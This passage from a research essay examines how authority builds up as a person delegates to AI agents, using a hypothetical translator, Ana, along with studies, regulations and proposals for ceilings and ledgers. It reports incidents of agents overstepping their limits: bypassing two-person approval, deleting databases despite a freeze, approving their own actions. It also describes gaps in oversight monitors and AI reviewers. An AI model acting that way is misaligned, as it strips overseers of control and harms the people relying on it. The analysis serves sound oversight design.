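Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%). Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the work before using it.

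A more serious limitation for measuring accumulated authority is that the researchers had to judge each action separately and couldn't reconstruct how actions combined. A $90 quote, a choice of subcontractor and a $45 payment could each look minor in such data, even if one agent had used them to run a whole job.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) comes closer to measuring the share of decisions handed over. The study used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people and judge who had made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

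Combining those two figures would be misleading. In a session with 10 decisions of each kind, a person with these shares would make 7 planning decisions and 2 execution decisions, or 45% of the 20. If the researchers divided the same execution work into 40 smaller decisions, the person would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions, or 30% of the 50, without giving up any more authority. Reporting planning and execution separately avoids this problem and fits the distinction Chin and colleagues draw between levels of control.

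### Earned trust or fading attention

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. The company links this to approval fatigue, but the figure alone doesn't show how carefully people consider the requests.

Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests are bad. A careful user who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93% of requests. A bored user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 65 of the bad ones. Only the careful user has much real authority, but researchers couldn't tell the two apart without knowing which requests deserved a refusal.

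There is reasonable evidence that experienced users have learned when to trust agents. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The June study found that people who showed expert knowledge of a task set off about 12 actions with each instruction, while novices set off five. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. So the people who delegate most per instruction are often those best able to direct the work.

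People may also save their attention for the requests that need it. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed practitioners, 76.6% of whom said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% of whom said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they behave as they say, a high approval rate for routine requests is not worrying.

The evidence for fading attention is also substantial. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while others happened because the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they supply context or corrections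 in only about 3% of turns.

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026), 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was almost as high, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. This gap in supervision is concerning because an agent can delete data or read a password while producing good code.

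Wu and colleagues also found no sign that people who gave agents more freedom made up for it with other precautions. Greater autonomy went with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons, and it was unrelated to safeguard use in all 110 comparisons involving safeguards. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help much. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

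These are self-reports from volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a paid survey service. They don't show how many bad requests anyone approved, but they count against assuming that people who have stopped checking requests still watch just as closely in some other way.

People sometimes can't judge a request because it contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of reports about agents mishandling files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and even an attentive user can't tell from the command alone what that code does.

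Both explanations can be true of the same person. Ana might stop reading quotes in March because the first 50 were good, and by November be unable to recognize a bad one. I think the evidence supports earned trust as a reason people start approving automatically, but it doesn't show that they stay alert afterwards. The rise in interruptions is encouraging, but a user who no longer checks actions beforehand has more of them to stop once they are under way.

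Approval rates will also become less useful as software handles more of the requests, because a user who sees only a few could approve each one carefully and still know little about what the agent does. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its automatic review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

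Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that stored approvals from ordinary work let coding agents take a growing share of their later actions without asking. The rates varied widely by product.

### Decisions that people hand over in conversation

People can also hand over decisions without granting an AI any permission to act, as when a driver stops checking an assistant's directions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

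They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. Claude models filtered out irrelevant conversations and rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

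| Potential effect | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

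The last row is the most relevant to Ana. Handing over a few decisions is fairly common, while handing over many at once is very rare. But the researchers looked at each conversation separately. Someone who let Claude settle a different matter in each of eight conversations could get eight mild or moderate ratings and no severe ones, even though she had handed over a good deal in total. Sharma and colleagues warn that repeated instances can compound.

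They found stronger evidence that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. Some, for example, sent messages Claude had drafted and then said they regretted it. The true rate is probably higher, since many people who regret taking advice never go back to the chatbot to say so.

The study also casts doubt on using satisfaction as a measure of consent. In a separate sample of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got more positive ratings than average, but ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values. Most of these users had asked for help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and seemed to like the answer until they acted on it. In the same sample, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, which could reflect a change in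 how people use AI or only in who leaves ratings.

Disempowerment in this sense differs from giving up authority. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone can be compatible with a person's values, and that losing the ability to navigate by the stars needn't disempower anyone who has GPS. Ana could hand over all 64 decisions and show no sign of disempowerment if the agent did what she wanted. Someone who made every decision herself could still be disempowered if she acted on false beliefs that a chatbot had encouraged.

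### What a usable measure would need

A usable measure would have to report several figures, because a single score would hide the difference between Ana and Ben. It would also have to cover authority that the agent has never used, and all of a person's agents, whichever companies make them. Records of what agents have done can't supply all of this, and many people don't keep them. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

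Someone would need to decide in advance what counts as one decision and how much each kind matters. Ana is the best person to set the weights, since she knows which clients she most needs to keep. She should then keep the definitions and weights fixed. If in June she halves the weight for choosing subcontractors, her total will fall by $1,000 even though the agent has just as much authority.

Researchers or software companies could measure real authority by testing whether people refuse requests they ought to refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Ting Yan used a simulated agent designed to go beyond what its user had asked. Yan knew which actions were overreach and could therefore count how many of them people blocked. With Ana's consent, her software could do something similar by occasionally including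 a harmless test request, such as asking her to approve a quote at a tenth of her usual price, which it would never send.

Ten such requests would give a rough answer. Someone who notices only half of bad requests would catch eight or more out of ten 5% of the time, so a score of eight would be fairly good evidence that Ana was paying attention. She would need to repeat the test every few months because attention can fade.

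Test requests can't measure Ana's supervision of decisions that never reach her. For those, the software could show her a sample of the agent's decisions, with the facts it had at the time, and ask what she would have done. The sample shouldn't be purely random, because ten random decisions from an average week would include only one or two about subcontractors, even though those decisions carry almost half the weight.

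## Whether purpose limits and fixed ceilings stop authority from spreading

The total authority Ana has given her AI agent can keep growing even if she knows how much she has handed over. A purpose limit would restrict what the agent may use each permission for, and a fixed ceiling would restrict how much it may do. European law already applies purpose limits to personal data, but fixed ceilings for AI agents are mostly a proposal.

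### Function creep

Function creep occurs when a system or power spreads beyond the purpose for which people first accepted it. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz gives the example of a system that controls entry to company grounds, which an employer later uses to track attendance or check for face masks.

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found no paper about the concept itself. It defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly meant to do. Under this definition, a system that does more of the same has not undergone function creep, because the change has to be one of kind, even though it looks like one of degree.

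According to Koops, function creep differs from innovation because people don't sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative and needs discussion. Suppose the company behind Ana's agent told her in December that the agent could now negotiate with clients, and asked whether she wanted it to. If she said yes, that would be ordinary change. The agent would have the same power if it started negotiating under her old permission to answer routine email, but that would be function creep. Function creep is therefore partly a failure to ask, and it can happen even if the result is good.

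Ana's eight grants are a harder case because she read a request for each one and clicked "allow". But nobody acknowledged that grant 8 turned an assistant into something that could run small jobs alone. Together, the grants fit Koops's definition, even if no single grant does.

Kornweitz argues that function creep should not be treated as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of such systems. A new function can also cause trouble before anyone uses it. When the UN's World Food Programme announced a partnership with the American data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to its database of aid recipients.

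### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Purpose limitation is the main legal answer to function creep. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They may not later process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

A new purpose can be compatible with the old one without being the same. If an organization has neither the person's consent to the new use nor a law that provides for it, Article 6(4) requires it to judge compatibility by considering, among other things, the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards.

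Suppose Ana works in the EU and gives her agent access to her email so it can arrange meetings. In March a client, Luis, asks to move a call because he has a hospital appointment, and mentions what he paid for his last translation. In August the agent starts quoting prices for small jobs. It could use Luis's March message to check his usual rate, or to work out how desperate he is and charge him more.

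| Factor | Checking his usual rate | Working out how much he would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link between purposes | Fairly close, since both concern arranging work with him | Weak |
| Context | He would expect his translator to remember it | He wrote only to move a call |
| Nature of the data | A past price | Information about his health |
| Consequences | A consistent price | Perhaps $140 instead of $90 |
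| Safeguards | The agent can store the rate and nothing else | The agent needs the personal details |

Checking his rate is probably compatible with the original purpose, but exploiting his situation probably isn't. The law doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets, though, and many uses would fall between these two. Ana's settings page would show "access to email" in both cases, so it wouldn't help.

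The test also protects Luis, not Ana. Legally, she would be the controller, the party that decides why and how to process his data, so she would be responsible for what her agent did with it. Purpose limitation can protect her only by analogy, as a rule that the agent may use each permission only for the purpose she gave it for. Shane Mac had connected his bank for a private report, so software that enforced such a rule would have kept his balance out of his company's Slack.

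The same rule wouldn't stop Ana's agent from running small jobs alone, because at each step it uses a permission for exactly the purpose she had in mind. Purpose limits only prevent an agent from using a permission for some other purpose, so the agent can still combine several permissions if it uses each one as intended.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) identified agentic AI as an area of concern in a 2025 strategy, according to the law firm Wiggin. In a January 2026 report, the ICO warned that organizations may set purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. Its examples of poor implementation include systems without clear purposes and systems connected to databases they don't need.

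Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, concludes that an organization needs a clear purpose for the information its agent processes. The ICO describes the report as its early thoughts, and the warning doesn't establish how broad a purpose can be. "Running Ana's business" is specific in one sense, but it would cover everything her agent does.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, warns in a longer guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), that bringing an agent into existing work can introduce new purposes. It says that organizations must tell people before reusing their data for a new purpose, and that using an AI agent "is not a purpose in itself". Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* notes that an agent serving several activities risks "purpose drift", so it is important to separate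 its memories. Ana's agent would then keep what it learned while arranging Luis's call apart from what it uses to set prices.

The AEPD also describes a limit on combinations, the "Rule of 2", which comes from computer security. Without further safeguards, an agent should do at most two of these three things:

- process information from sources that nobody has checked
- reach sensitive information
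- take actions automatically

An agent does all three if it reads any incoming email, has unrestricted access to the user's sensitive information and sends replies by itself. The AEPD says organizations should not allow this configuration. Ana's agent has been doing all three since grant 3. She could comply by approving its outgoing messages or by letting it handle email only from sources she had checked.

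The rule is much easier to apply than a review of 247 sets of grants, but it doesn't limit an agent's total authority. An agent that dealt only with trusted clients could satisfy the rule and still make all 100 of Ana's decisions. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security, and its guide doesn't cover people who use agents in their private lives.

### Incidents in which authority spread

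Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for this problem in two databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 public records in total (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026). They kept 695 incidents in which an agent failed in its dealings with people and sorted them into 12 types, which can overlap.

They classed 44 incidents as overextension of delegated authority, in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. In 28 of these, the agent had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. The other 16 mostly involved access to information. Microsoft Copilot, for example, kept returning content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners made them private or deleted them.

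In a much larger group of 261 incidents, an agent went beyond its task. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A purpose limit that distinguished finding from buying would have prevented the purchase.

The clearest case of inherited authority involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigned it to fix a bug, and Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access. Changes to live systems normally needed two people to sign off, but this access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues take this account from a database entry that summarizes press reports, so the details are less certain than those of an official investigation would be.

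They point out that Kiro received a set of permissions and also took the engineer's place in an approval process. An AI could take someone's place in this way without any elevated access. Suppose a company requires two managers to approve every invoice over $10,000, and both let the same AI agent approve invoices for them. The company still records two approvals, but one system has made both decisions. Each manager delegated only their own approval, and neither agreed to remove the second check.

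The counts can't show how common such cases are. Overextension appears in about 12% of the high-autonomy incidents and 4% of the others, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences like this. High-autonomy incidents come mostly from recent years, and journalists choose which failures to report. The databases probably contain too many severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language stories, and too few failures that companies caught internally.

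The researchers also missed an estimated 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of the total. When they checked 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study.

The biggest gap in these databases for the question of consent is that they record only harm and controversy. If Ana's agent runs 300 small jobs without a complaint, the databases record none of them, even though she may never have agreed to the arrangement. The entries also omit how many actions an agent took after its last human input and whether it had to pass a checkpoint.

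Still, individual incidents show why describing a purpose isn't enough. A coding agent at PocketOS used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains. The token also gave access to live data, and the agent deleted the company's database and backups in about nine seconds. Another agent, made by Replit, deleted a company founder's database despite an explicit freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still violate the prohibition.

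### Fixed ceilings on each grant

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a boundary that software outside the agent would enforce. When Ana makes a grant, she fixes a ceiling, B, which is the set of all effects the agent could ever have under that grant. The agent may start with less. As the work changes, the system proposes what the agent should be allowed to do now, and a separate program called a monitor keeps only what falls within the ceiling:

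active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both sets". Suppose B for grant 3 contains thanking clients, confirming receipt and rescheduling meetings. In December the system proposes rescheduling meetings and negotiating refunds. Only rescheduling is in both sets, so the agent can't negotiate refunds, however good it has become at negotiating.

The system may reduce the agent's authority at any time. To increase it within the ceiling, the system needs the kind of evidence Ana specified in the grant, such as a record of successful work. Raising the ceiling itself requires a new grant, whatever the evidence. But if the agent can produce the evidence itself, the ceiling B is the only firm guarantee. Ana should therefore consent as if she were granting everything under the ceiling from the first day.

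A grant also lists the changes it survives. Ana might let grant 3 survive small updates to the agent's model but not a new tool, a new sub-agent or a different model provider. If one of those last three changes occurs, the monitor suspends the grant until someone intervenes, even if the agent isn't asking to do anything new. Zhang and Zhang also count moving to a new phase of work as a change. For example, an agent that goes from drafting emails to sending them may have the same model and tools, but its mistakes now reach other people.

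This would deal with much of the growth that happens without any action by the principal. Zhang and Zhang prove that however the agent changes, everything it does that the system is meant to control falls within at least one ceiling that the user issued. The proof is short. The effects of an action fall within what the agent requested, the request falls within its active authority, and its active authority falls within the ceiling. This depends on four assumptions:

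- The monitor checks every action that could have a controlled effect.
- The request, as the monitor verifies it, covers everything the action really does.
- The agent's active authority, and any authority it passes to a sub-agent, stays within a ceiling the user issued.
- The agent can't alter the monitor.

(In a more detailed version, the monitor must also justify each action under a single grant, so the agent can't combine two grants to permit one action.)

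The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that is allowed to run tests on one computer. Someone installs a service that can send data over the internet, but the monitor has no record of it. When the agent requests a test that passes its results to the new service, the monitor classifies it as an ordinary local test and approves it, and it will make the same mistake every time. Zhang and Zhang don't measure how often such failures would happen in real products.

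### Why a ceiling on each grant doesn't limit the sum

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agent stays within the union of Ana's ceilings, meaning everything that at least one of them allows. Every new grant can enlarge that union. The system can enforce eight ceilings perfectly while the agent makes 64 of her decisions, because each decision falls within one of the eight.

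The bill payments show the same gap within a single grant. Grant 4 sets a $50 limit on each bill but no limit on the number of bills. A fraudster who learned this could send 40 fake invoices for $49 each, and each payment would be within the limit even though the total would be nearly $2,000.

Zhang and Zhang's model can limit the number of actions under a grant. With a budget of five payments, the agent could spend no more than $250 before Ana renewed the grant. But she would also have to control what it spent under her grants for subscriptions and subcontractors, because separate budgets add up just as separate permissions do.

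The theorem also does not cover information that passes from one permitted action to another. For example, an agent could read a secret under one grant and reveal it in a message sent under another. Zhang and Zhang find a similar problem with the list of changes, because changes that are harmless individually can open a route when combined. They call this "compositional drift" and describe it as the main problem their model leaves unsolved.

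### What a ceiling across grants would require

A ceiling on accumulated authority needs a unit that all the grants share, and money is the easiest. If Ana allows the agent to spend $250 a week in total, the system needs a rule for when spending counts. A subcontractor's $45 fee should count when the agent hires her, because Ana owes the money from then on, and it shouldn't count again when the agent pays the bill.

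The system also has to set money aside before an agent acts. Suppose Ana uses two agents and has $20 left for the week. If both check the balance at the same moment, each can approve a $15 purchase, and together they will exceed the limit by $10. To prevent this, the system must reserve $15 for the first agent before it answers the second.

Whoever enforces the ceiling must be able to see the spending of every agent Ana uses, including those from rival companies. Her bank could do this for payments. She could open a separate account, move $250 into it each week and connect all her agents to that account alone. No AI company would need to cooperate. But an agent could still agree to pay subcontractors more than the account held, and Ana would owe the difference.

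Authority that doesn't involve payments needs other ceilings, which would stop her at different points. The table uses the counts and weights from her earlier grants.

| Ceiling | First grant it refuses |
| --- | --- |
| At most 50 of her 100 decisions | Grant 7, accepting small jobs |
| At most $2,500 of weight, counting stakes and reversibility | Grant 8, choosing subcontractors |
| No agent may quote, accept, hire and pay for the same job | Grant 8 |
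| At most $250 a week in spending | None, since it stops payments instead |

The limit on decisions wouldn't reliably keep an agent from being able to run small jobs alone, because Ana could have made the necessary grants first. The rule against combining all four steps would prevent this, and she could apply it without fully withdrawing any grant. For example, the agent could do everything else but have to show her each new client before accepting a job. It accepts seven small jobs a week, so she would check at most seven clients a week. If her agents came from different companies, someone would also need to keep a record of all her grants to notice when several agents together could do the whole job.

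Finally, raising the ceiling must be a separate decision from making a grant. In Zhang and Zhang's model, each new grant brings its own ceiling, so Ana can raise the total by clicking "allow", which she has already done eight times. With a ceiling of 50 decisions across all her grants, the click for grant 7 should fail. To go further, she would have to open the ceiling setting and change 50 to 54, which would make her consider the total. People choose a stopping point in advance for the same reason, but here the software would enforce it.

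### Whether narrow limits would make an assistant useless

A general assistant is valuable largely because it can handle things its user didn't foresee. Suppose an airline cancels Ana's flight to a client meeting. Her agent has to read the airline's email, check her calendar, write to the client and buy a train ticket. If each permission had a narrow purpose, Ana might have to approve four requests at the airport. *Overlaying Governance* similarly argues that nobody can realistically list every operation an agent may need.

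Zhang and Zhang accept that a ceiling set too low interrupts useful work. Frequent interruptions can also make the limit less effective. If Ana's limits caught one in 20 of the agent's 64 weekly decisions, she would get about three requests a week and could read each one properly. If they caught one in three, she would get about 21, and approval fatigue would be much more likely. She could end up with less control than under looser limits, where she read each request carefully.

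The objection is strong against limits that divide Ana's work into many narrow subjects, but much weaker against limits on consequences. Ana could let the agent do anything for her business as long as it costs less than $100, she can undo it, and it doesn't commit her to a new client. The agent could then buy an $80 refundable ticket and tell the client about the delay, but it couldn't accept a job from a stranger without her approval. Wang and colleagues conclude from the incidents they studied that users need more controls like these, between letting an agent run freely and switching it off.

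Purpose limits would still be needed alongside limits on consequences, because an organization that uses personal data has to specify why, and the consequences of reading something are hard to foresee. Mac's agent could only read his bank accounts, and that access would have passed any test based on cost. Purpose limits therefore make sense mainly for what an agent may read and pass on, and ceilings mainly for what it may do.

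There is little evidence about whether people would use such limits well. In Ting Yan's experiment, writing rules in advance mostly postponed people's approval of overreaching actions. A ceiling that only triggered another request for approval could fail in the same way. A ceiling that blocked the action until Ana changed it would be firmer, but she might set it too high at the start or raise it whenever it got in her way.

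Ana could test a ceiling before adopting it. Zhang and Zhang suggest replaying the same tasks under controlled changes to the agent, and counting both the actions that get past the limits and the harmless changes that cause an interruption. More simply, Ana could check which of last month's actions a proposed ceiling would have stopped. If it would have stopped 12 and she would have wanted to stop ten of them, the ceiling is probably worth having. If she would have approved all 12, it may be too low.

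## Whether a ledger and regular reviews make the total visible

A ceiling that covers several agents works only if somebody knows every grant Ana has made, to any company. Ana herself has no list of them. A delegation ledger would give her a single record of all her grants, with the scope, date, purpose and use of each.

### What a ledger would record

Surapani and colleagues want every delegation to name the permitted operations, resources and recipients, the time window, the purpose, and how far the agent may pass the authority on. A ledger needs all of these, plus some fields that change after the grant, such as when the agent last used it. Three of Ana's entries might look like this:

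| Field | Grant 4 | Grant 6 | Grant 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granted by | Ana, clicking "allow" | Ana, clicking "allow" | Ana, clicking "allow" |
| Granted to | Her agent, through her bank | Her agent, through her mailbox | Her agent, through her mailbox |
| Purpose | Pay routine bills on time | Answer small enquiries quickly | Get small jobs translated |
| Scope | Pay bills that arrive by email | Send a price to anyone who asks | Pick a translator, send the text, agree a fee |
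| Limits | $50 a bill, any number of bills | $500 a job, any number of jobs | None |
| Date | May 12 | August 10 | November 20 |
| Expiry | None | None | None |
| Last used | December 3 | December 4 | December 4 |
| Last reviewed by Ana | Never | Never | Never |
| Passed on to | Nobody | Nobody | Subcontractors, who may use agents of their own |
| Combines with | Grant 5; grants 6, 7 and 8 | Grants 4, 7 and 8 | Grants 4, 6 and 7 |

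None of these would alarm her. The more useful part is an extra entry for what several grants allow together:

| Field | Combined entry |
| --- | --- |
| Grants | 4, 6, 7 and 8 |
| What they allow together | Running a small job from quote to payment without Ana |
| Possible since | November 20, when Ana made grant 8 |
| Limit on the whole | None |
| Effect of adding grant 2 | Ana may never hear of the client |
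| Times used | 9 jobs |
| Ana's answer about the combination | Nobody has asked her |

The software could produce this without examining every set of grants. It could keep the list of combined effects used to measure Ana's total and check it whenever she makes a new grant. On November 20 it would have found that grant 8 completed a set, and it could have asked her about the whole job before switching the grant on. Companies run a similar check on their staff under separation-of-duties rules, which stop one employee from, say, both adding a supplier and paying it.

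The check works only if the ledger describes every grant in the same terms. If one company calls a permission "send quotes" and another calls it "write access to mail", the software has to recognize that the second includes the first. Surapani and colleagues report that agent systems don't share a vocabulary for scope. They also rated whether ten families of security mechanisms limit what an agent can piece together from individually permitted steps. They rated two families "partial" and eight "none".

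### Why Ana also needs a log of actions

The ledger records what the agent may do, and a log records what it did. Ana needs the ledger to see authority that the agent hasn't used yet. If the agent has never hired a subcontractor, for example, the log won't show that it may. She needs the log to see whether the agent kept to the purpose of a grant, which the ledger can't show.

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for an industry group on digital identity, notes that computer systems' logs typically record who did what, to what and when, but not who delegated which permission to whom. In its example, Alice owns a file and lets Bob read it. Bob asks her to let Carol read it too, and she does. The log records that Alice added Carol, but not that Bob asked. If Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice can't tell from the log who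 vouched for Carol.

The gap can be wider with AI agents. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where coding agents worked through the lead engineer's account. While the company enforced its approval rule, every change to the main code had a recorded approval, but agents had submitted the approvals for 71 of those changes. Account records showed which account had acted, and transcripts showed which actions came from agents, but neither showed who had decided. The company plans to give its agents their own identity, which would at least separate their approvals from the engineer's.

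Ana would have the same trouble if she gave the agent her passwords. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to telling a friend your secret code for a nightclub. The club can't tell which of you came in, and you can't shut your friend out without changing your own code.

Labeling every action in the log with the number of the grant that allowed it would help. Ana could then look for actions without a number, which would mean that the agent had gone beyond its grants or that nobody had recorded the grant. Few organizations seem close to this. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

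### Consent receipts and delegation tokens

Privacy specialists have designed something like a ledger entry for personal data. When someone consents to a company's use of her data, the company stores a consent record and can give her a copy, called a consent receipt. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group, wrote an early specification for receipts, and an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 27560, builds on it.

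Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024), in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA*, explain how it works. A record has four parts:

- a header with an identifier and a date
- details of the processing, such as its purpose, the data involved and how long the company will store them
- the parties, including any third parties that receive the data
- events, such as giving or withdrawing consent

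A receipt can copy all of this, but the only things it must contain are its own identifier and the version of the format. Pandit and colleagues add that companies make little use of receipts and that no law requires them.

The purpose, parties and events would carry over easily to grants of authority, but assembling the receipts would be harder. ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023) says the receipt is for the individual's own recordkeeping, but it doesn't specify a protocol for exchanging receipts. If Ana had receipts from ten companies, she might have to build the ledger by hand. This may change, since the specification was under revision in July 2026, according to StandICT.eu's *Privacy technologies*.

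A receipt also can't stop an agent from doing anything. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a record that the bank or mail service could check before it let an agent act. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "log in with" buttons and app connections, and uses three tokens, or small digital certificates:

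1. Ana logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies her.
2. She registers her agent, which gets a token describing it and perhaps its limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It can set out what the agent may do, and it should give conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has revoked it. It may also link to a log.
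4. When the agent asks her bank to pay a bill, the bank checks the tokens before it agrees.

Ana could build most of a ledger by keeping copies of all her delegation tokens in one place. South and colleagues also point to User-Managed Access, an existing extension of OAuth that would let someone with several agents set her rules once for all of them. The software that applies those rules would be a good place to keep a ledger, since it would need a record of all her agents. But their framework is a proposal, and each token describes a single delegation without showing what it allows in combination with the others.

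### What users can view, edit and revoke today

People manage grants on account pages that list connected apps. Many of these connections use OAuth, which lets a user approve an app's request once and then lets the app in without asking again. South and colleagues explain that the designers of OAuth wanted access to continue while the user is away. Ana's mail provider can list the apps that reach her mail, and her agent's company can list the services she has connected, but neither list covers everything.

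Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 to see what users could control:

| Agent | What users could set | What they could change or take back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | The setting, but not Claude's habit of sometimes approving its own actions under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Access to files and folders, on request | Nothing inside the app once they had granted access |
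| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action that needed permission | No advance approvals existed to take back |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for its remote browser | Nothing |
| Codex | Approval by the user or by an automatic reviewer | The reviewer, but only for all tools at once |

Users who wanted to permanently revoke Cowork's access to a folder had to do so through their operating system, if it offered a way, or uninstall the app. These products change quickly, and ChatGPT now offers a looser setting called "Allow read actions".

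Research prototypes were worse in this respect. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two learned from what users allowed or denied but gave them no way to undo that learning. If Ana approved one payment on a busy afternoon, such a system might treat it as her policy from then on.

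Michael and Roesner don't describe any product that shows one total across providers, and neither do Surapani and colleagues. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the first survey covered agents from only two companies and the second reviewed mainly research papers. But a company would struggle to produce such a total without other companies' records, and those companies have little reason to share them.

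### How well organizations review access

Large organizations have a similar problem with employees, who may keep access to systems they no longer need. Their usual remedy is the access review, which Groll (2025) describes in a dissertation on access control. A responsible person, such as a department head, goes through a list of who may use what and decides whether each right is legitimate, and the organization revokes the rights she rejects. In Microsoft's access review product, reviewers can change their answers until the review ends, and anyone they reject keeps access until then unless an administrator stops the review early (*Review access to groups and applications in access reviews*).

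People who review access rights revoke very few of them. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of the rights they reviewed. Ten experts interviewed for the paper estimated that about 22.8% of the rights in mid-sized and large organizations are excessive. If that held in this case and every removal was correct, the reviewers caught about one excessive right in 19. The comparison is loose because the experts weren't estimating that company's rate.

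The 1.2% removal rate also allows only a rough estimate of how many reviewers approved their whole list unchanged. If each right had an independent 1.2% chance of removal, a reviewer with 40 rights to check would keep all of them 62% of the time. Removals probably cluster, for example when someone has left a department, so the true share may be higher.

Carelessness only partly explains this. Baumer and colleagues point out that a reviewer who wrongly removes a right gets the blame when a colleague soon can't work, but if she wrongly keeps one, usually nothing happens, and she shares the responsibility with everyone who approved it before her. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), which draws on interviews, also cites the size of the task, its technical complexity and how often it recurs. It is also hard to make reviewers think. One of Baumer's experts required a note on each right, and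 a reviewer filled every box with question marks.

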